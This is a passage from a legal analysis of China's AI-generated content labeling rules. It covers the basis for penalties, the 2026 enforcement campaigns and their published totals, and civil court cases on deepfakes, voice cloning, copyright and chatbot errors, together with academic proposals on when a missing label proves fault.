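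Zhang and Li's case for a labeling duty is more convincing for developers. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has no provider to add the label, so the file may reach a platform with no label in its metadata. A duty on the developer would cover some of these files, although a skilled user could presumably switch the labeling off.

### Where the power to punish comes from

The Labeling Measures cannot create penalties. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only statutes, regulations and rules to do so, not other normative documents. Departmental rules may create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities that enforce the Measures must therefore use penalties set by higher-ranking law.

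The algorithm recommendation provisions are the most direct basis for enforcement against platforms. Under Article 31, if no higher law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn or publicly criticize a service that finds unlabeled synthetic content and spreads it without adding a label. If the service refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a company the size of ByteDance.

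Under Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, providers that violate the Provisions face the penalties set in statutes and administrative regulations. The Provisions list the Cybersecurity Law first among the statutes on which they are based. An amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised the fines for several existing offenses and added an article on AI, which provides for supporting research and computing power, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision. The new article does not mention labels. The CAC nevertheless cited the Cybersecurity Law when it punished three ByteDance products in April 2026, according to Reuters. It is unclear which duty in the law a provider breaches by omitting a label, and therefore how large the fine could be.

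The agencies divide the work informally. Qian finds that the CAC focuses on providers and platforms while the police pursue people who use AI to spread false news, and that nobody outside the agencies knows how they refer cases to each other.

Most users never encounter either of them. When the CAC wants accounts closed, it usually has the platforms close them under their user agreements, the same authority the platform had over Tang. A person who loses an account will often have only a contract claim, even if the state pressured the platform to close it.

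### The enforcement record of 2026

Only a few of the published actions are about labels alone. In the earliest, in November 2025, the CAC issued warnings and correction orders to mobile apps and had some removed from app stores (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*).

The best-known case followed on 28 April 2026. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, names the three products as the video editor CapCut (Jianying), the character app Catbox (Maoxiang) and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng). The authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings. They also penalized the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), but Reuters notes that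 the CAC gave no details. Dreamina is the service that sells unmarked output to subscribers, but it is not known whether that was the violation.

A much smaller company fared worse in September, when the regulator ordered its WeChat mini-program offline. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes the program, which was from Sichuan and offered chat and image generation. It had no visible labels, no implicit labels in its metadata and no labels on exported files, and it had skipped a required security assessment. Because of the missing assessment, it is hard to say what penalty the labeling failures alone would have brought, but the case shows that inspectors check inside files as well as on screen.

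The large totals are harder to interpret because nearly all of them mix missing labels with other problems. In February, the CAC had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Yonnex Li, 2026) reported this as the first major labeling action. But the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin lists the notice under a title about false information spread without AI labels, so harmless unlabeled videos may not have been the target. The March totals come from MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), and the July totals come from a CAC statement on ifeng.com and a report in Science and Technology Daily.

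| Announced in 2026 | Accounts | Content removed | What the totals cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Over 13,000 | 543,000 items | False information without AI labels |
| March | Over 3,400 | Over 37,000 videos | Unlabeled AI content, invented drama and staged marketing |
| 6 July | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million items | AI misuse, including unregistered models, data poisoning and missing labels |
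| 10 July | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 videos | Short videos without the required content tags |
| 2 September | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million items | AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors |

The July and September totals for AI misuse come from one campaign, which began in April. The September count of items is lower than the July count, so it presumably covers only the second phase. Missing labels were among the targets of the first phase but not among those announced for the second. The 5.61 million figure therefore does not measure labeling enforcement.

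The 10 July figures are about tags but, judging by the published examples, not mainly about AI. The examples include a staged scene of a single father delivering food with his child and an invented rescue by the owner of a Bentley, both of which could be made with actors and a phone camera. The same report lists 1.275 million corrected or added tags, several times the number of videos removed, so platforms mostly fixed the tags and left the videos up.

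OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, gives a still larger figure. The summary refers to AI videos "and other content", so the figure may include staged videos too.

The CAC's compliance figures are more favorable. Yu reports that Douyin, Bilibili, RedNote, Weibo and other major platforms added notices to more than 220 million pieces of content in the first four months, or about 1.8 million a day. Qian puts daily uploads at over 9 million posts on RedNote alone and more than 130 million videos across the Chinese internet. Most of these are presumably not AI-generated, but nobody has published the share that is, so the 220 million could be nearly all of the AI content on those platforms or a small part of it.

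Direct observation suggests that much unlabeled content gets through. Qian cites a ChinaTalk researcher who found many unlabeled AI videos on RedNote in February 2026, and in early June Qian still found clearly AI-generated videos without labels there and on WeChat's video channels. These are individual impressions, not a sample, and they predate the compulsory tags of 14 June. They still show that compliance was not close to complete after the first nine months.

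Qian doubts that regulators are aiming for full compliance. In Qian's account, they tolerate some unlabeled content and use periodic campaigns to keep it from growing. The record fits this fairly well. Large companies receive warnings, platforms correct far more videos than they delete, and the largest numbers come from campaigns against content that would be objectionable even if it were labeled.

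## Deepfakes and missing labels in civil courts

### Why a label does not replace consent

The person shown in a labeled deepfake may still complain that nobody asked for permission. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires companies that offer tools for editing faces, voices and other biometric information to prompt users to notify the person they are editing and obtain that person's separate consent. The company only has to give the prompt, and the user is responsible for getting the consent. The article makes no exception for labeled content.

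Someone who appears in a deepfake without consent can sue under several rights, each with its own test. A claim under the right to one's portrait depends mainly on whether the image identifies the person, and courts apply a similar test to voices. Article 1019 of the Civil Code specifically forbids infringing the portrait right by forging a likeness with technology. A reputation claim requires false or insulting content that lowers other people's opinion of the person. The right to personal information covers the collection and use of someone's data, and a company can violate it even if nobody would recognize the person in the finished video.

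None of these claims requires viewers to have believed the fake was real. In one of the Beijing Internet Court's model cases, Sun, a member of a photography chat group, used AI software to turn the profile photo of another member, Cheng, into a revealing anime-style picture and posted it to the group. Sun then privately sent Cheng versions with wooden legs or three arms. The group could already see that the picture was fake, so a label would have added no information. The court still found that the group picture infringed Cheng's portrait and reputation rights, and that the private ones violated Cheng's dignity.

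Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), of the China University of Political Science and Law, make a similar point about pornographic deepfakes in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* ("The Normative Sources of the Duty of Care for Users of Generative Artificial Intelligence"). A labeled fake still circulates and hurts the victim, so they conclude that labeling is not a defense to a tort claim.

### Liao's missing face

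In a face swap, the person whose face is added usually has an easier case than the person whose face is replaced. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports a ruling for an actress whose face appeared on a character in a short drama she had not acted in. The court ordered two companies, including one whose video platform carried the drama, to apologize publicly and compensate her.

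Liao made short videos in historical Chinese style and had a large following. A company took a series of the videos and replaced Liao's face with faces from its own photographs. It offered the results as templates in a face-swapping app, where paying members could unlock all the swapping functions. The makeup, hair, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts all matched Liao's originals. The company argued that the face was no longer Liao's, and that it had not processed Liao's personal information, because another firm supplied the swapping technology.

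The court agreed with the company about the portrait. It reasoned that a portrait centers on the face but can include a distinctive body part, voice or movement that identifies one person. It considered makeup, costumes and lighting separable from the person, and thought viewers of the templates would recognize someone other than Liao. The court also found that the templates did not disparage or deface Liao's image.

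But the court rejected the company's argument about personal information. To make a template, the company had to collect videos showing Liao's face and use an algorithm to blend the features and expressions in them with those of the new face. This counted as processing personal information, and Liao had not consented to it. The court ordered the company to apologize in writing and compensate Liao for emotional harm.

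Removing Liao's face therefore defeated the portrait claim but gave rise to the personal information claim. These outcomes are consistent if the portrait right protects people from appearing in images without their consent, while the right to personal information protects them from what a company does with their data beforehand. An "AI生成" label on the templates would have been irrelevant to both claims. The court left any copyright claim over the videos to whoever held the rights in them.

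Ruan Shenyu (2026), an assistant professor at Renmin University's law school, thinks courts have too much discretion when they weigh all the features of an image together. The abstract of *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准* ("Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence") proposes a separate test for each interest at stake:

| Interest | Who must be able to recognize the person |
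|---|---|
| Dignity | The person shown |
| Identity | People who know the person, and who are sure that it can be nobody else |
| Commercial value | The general public, at a glance and without the original beside it |

Liao's templates would almost certainly fail the commercial test, because they showed another face. The result under the identity test is less clear. Devoted followers might have been sure whose videos these were, but it is debatable whether they would have recognized Liao or only the videos. The dignity test would fit Sun's private messages, which only Cheng had to recognize, but the court had already protected Cheng in that case through a general right to dignity. The dignity test, the loosest of the three, may therefore change which right a plaintiff sues under more often than it changes who wins.

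*Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) describes bloggers who accused the AI-made series *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of copying their facial features, outfits and makeup. Under the reasoning in Liao's case, the facial features could support a portrait claim, but the outfits and makeup alone could not.

Liu Wentao (2024), a lecturer at Sichuan University of Science and Engineering, treats labels and consent as separate duties in *AI换脸技术的应用风险及法律规制* ("Application Risk and Legal Regulation of AI Face-Changing Technology"). Liu objects that apps obtain "consent" through blanket privacy terms, and proposes that people give express consent for each type of use and be able to change it later. This would help people who upload their faces to an app, but it would have done little for Liao, who was in the app because the company had taken the videos from elsewhere.

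Two of Liu's other proposals go further toward protecting outsiders. Under one, a face-swapping app would share liability with the user who made an infringing video, since it supplies the tool and helps spread the result. Under the other, courts could award several times the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. Liu reasons that people misuse face swaps to make money, and that existing remedies are expensive to pursue and mild in effect. Having to pay a multiple of its gains would deter a company selling memberships more than having to write an apology.

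### Yin's synthetic voice

Yin, a voice actor, found videos circulating on several popular apps that used Yin's voice, and traced it to a text-to-speech product. A media company had earlier hired Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It passed the audio to a software company, which built the synthetic voice from a single recording and sold it through a cloud platform. A reseller bought the product for another technology company, which offered it on its own platform. Yin sued all five companies.

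The court held that a person's rights extend to an AI voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with that person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The synthetic voice closely matched Yin's in all three. The media company's copyright did not protect the defendants, because owning a recording does not include the right to let someone turn the speaker's voice into an AI product. Yin had agreed to make the recordings but had not agreed to that use.

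The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. The other three defendants owed none because the court found they were not at fault, but one of them, the company that ran the text-to-speech platform, had to apologize, as did the software company. An accurate label saying that software produced the speech would not have affected Yin's claim, which was about permission.

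In a related case, a well-known education expert surnamed Li sued a company whose online shop sold parenting books. A promoter working for the shop had combined footage of Li's lectures with an AI imitation of Li's voice. A label might have warned some customers that Li was not recommending the books, but the court based liability on the unauthorized use of Li's face and voice. It held the company jointly liable because it could have reviewed the promoter's videos and had not taken reasonable care to do so.

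### Whether a missing label proves fault

Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, a person who harms someone else's rights generally owes damages only if at fault. A missing label is most likely to matter in court as evidence of fault, since it may show that the defendant was careless but rarely shows that anyone's rights were infringed.

Liu Wentao would presume fault whenever someone who makes or reposts a face swap fails to label or declare it as required and an infringement results. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, in the Beijing Institute of Technology's journal, is more cautious. Its abstract notes that the legal connection between a labeling violation and an infringement is hard to explain, and says courts should settle where the duty belongs among the elements of a tort. The abstract also warns against stretching liability for missing labels too far, but does not say where the limit should be.

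In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* ("On Generative Artificial Intelligence's Tort Liability for Infringement of Right to Reputation"), Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao (2026) argues that a chatbot's output is the provider's own act, because the provider controls the data, algorithms and model behind it. The provider therefore can't defend itself as a neutral host that only has to respond to complaints. But it is liable only if at fault, which Cheng would determine in two steps. If the provider broke a legal duty meant to keep output accurate or prevent harmful content, a court should treat the violation itself as negligence. If it complied, or no such duty existed, the court should ask whether the technology of the time would have allowed it to prevent the error.

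A missing label probably does not meet the condition in the first step. Cheng names duties concerning training data, model alignment, content review and user management, but not labeling, and a label does not make content more accurate. Cheng is concerned with false statements about a person, which is a different problem from an unlabeled fake misleading people about its origin.

Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong focus on the user. They borrow from a German doctrine under which people who create or control a danger must protect others from it. In an early case, a vet called to the emergency slaughter of a cow with anthrax failed to protect a butcher with a wounded hand. By analogy, someone who uses AI should take reasonable care that the result doesn't harm third parties, which for ordinary users means labeling and checking it.

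Liu and Ma argue that users must label any deepfake, whether or not they upload it to a platform. Something counts as a deepfake if an ordinary social media user, scrolling quickly, might think it was real. They say users have a narrower duty to check, which covers content that is clearly illegal, discriminatory or false, and risks that the provider has told them about. They also read Article 9 of the Labeling Measures as letting users make the final decision on explicit labels, for instance when a label would spoil a satirical picture. That reading is hard to reconcile with the CAC's position that users who receive unlabeled output must label it before publishing.

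Proving fault may matter less for claims like Liao's. In an abstract on AI output that gets personal information wrong, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) argues that courts should presume fault when the defendant is a processor of personal information and require ordinary proof of fault otherwise. Under that presumption, a victim would not need a missing label to establish carelessness.

### Ultraman without a label

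The clearest example of a court treating a missing label as evidence of fault is a copyright case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The plaintiff held the exclusive Chinese license, and the defendant ran a website that used another company's model to produce pictures of Ultraman on request. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the pictures infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. According to *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, an analysis by the law firm KWM, the defendant argued that the rules on generative AI did not apply to it because it had not built the model. The court disagreed, since a company that offers the public a service through someone else's model is also a provider.

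When considering damages, the court found three failures of care: the website had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing intellectual property, and did not label its output. Liu and Ma cite the case as one where the court found the provider at fault for not labeling its pictures, but they omit the other two reasons.

The missing label was also the failure least connected to the plaintiff's loss. A complaints channel would have let the plaintiff ask for the pictures to stop, and a warning might have discouraged some users, but a labeled picture of Ultraman would still have been an unauthorized copy. The court reasoned that labels protect rights holders as well as the public's right to information. A label could help buyers tell an AI picture from a licensed one, but this reasoning does not explain how a label would have prevented the copying. The warning in *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*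 applies well to this part of the judgment.

The court awarded only 10,000 yuan. Xu Wei (2025) also argues for modest awards in personality rights cases, because a provider is normally merely negligent when its system generates infringing content, and few people usually see an exchange between one user and a machine. Xu would also exclude from these awards any harm caused by users spreading the output. Victims would then have to recover most of their losses from the user, who may be anonymous or have little money.

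Later copyright rulings did not rely on labels, judging by the summaries in Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. In a separate Ultraman case, users had trained and shared small add-on models that steered an image generator toward the character. The Hangzhou courts found that the platform should have known about the infringement and did not take the necessary measures. They held it liable for contributing to the infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. In November 2025 a Shanghai court found that a platform had taken reasonable care over a similar add-on for the animated character Medusa. It held the user who made the add-on directly liable, but not the platform.

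### A chatbot that promised compensation

In the Hangzhou chatbot case, notices about AI helped the defendant. On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about admissions at a college, which the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 identifies as a vocational college in Yunnan. The chatbot gave incorrect information about one of the college's campuses. When Liang objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to 浙江法治报's (2026) account of the trial, the chatbot admitted the error only after Liang gave it information from the college's website, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

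The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that software cannot make a binding promise and that the chatbot's statement did not express the company's intentions. It also treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to show fault. Strict liability, which applies to defective products, would have been easier to establish.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how the court then assessed the company's care. Providers must use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and tell users clearly about the service's limits, but the law does not require them to guarantee that every answer is accurate. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It had also completed the required security filings and assessments, and showed that it used several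 layers of safeguards. The court found no fault and no actual harm.

The reasoning is close to Cheng's, since both focus on the precautions providers take rather than on whether every answer is right. It can also be reconciled with Liu and Ma's view that a label is no defense, because the notices warned Liang, who was the person relying on the answer and could check it against the college's website. A notice to users does not protect Yin or the owner of Ultraman in this way, since they never saw it and could not have avoided the harm by being more careful. The content of the notice also matters, because the label "AI生成" only identifies where an answer came from, while the notices that helped this company also warned that the answer might be wrong. A provider could comply fully with the labeling standard without giving that warning.

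### "AI made it" as a defense

In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had published AI-generated videos about a deceased livestreaming host. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the videos falsely claimed that the host depended on pills and alcohol to work, suffered from insomnia and anxiety, and had to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over damage to its own reputation. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that the court rejected the user's defense that the AI was to blame. The court ordered the user to apologize publicly and pay compensation for economic losses.

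The court held that people must check AI content before they publish it. It also counted the videos' lack of an AI label and cited sources against the defendant. With a label, the defendant probably still would not have avoided liability. The label would have disclosed that the content was AI-generated, which is much the same point the court rejected as a defense, and a false story about an agency overworking its host can damage the agency whether a person or a program wrote it.

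A notice that the story was fiction might have helped more. Cheng discusses a user who asks a chatbot for a story in which a named person commits a robbery. The output does not defame that person, because the user knows it is invented. If the user shares the story without saying it is invented, the user may be liable, but the AI company should not be. Under that reasoning, readers need to know that the robbery never happened, which they cannot learn from an "AI-generated" label.

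How thoroughly users must check AI output is less settled. Liu and Ma's limited duty would cover these videos, since any reasonable person would look for evidence before publishing claims about someone's drinking and pills, but it might not cover a plausible mistake about a less sensitive subject. However, they also hold that users can foresee errors once a provider has explained its system's limits, so a notice like the one that protected the company in Hangzhou would make it harder for a user to claim to have trusted the answer. Providers have begun to include a duty to check in their contracts. DeepSeek's user agreement, which Cheng quotes, requires anyone who publishes its output to verify that it is true and accurate and to mark it clearly as AI-generated.
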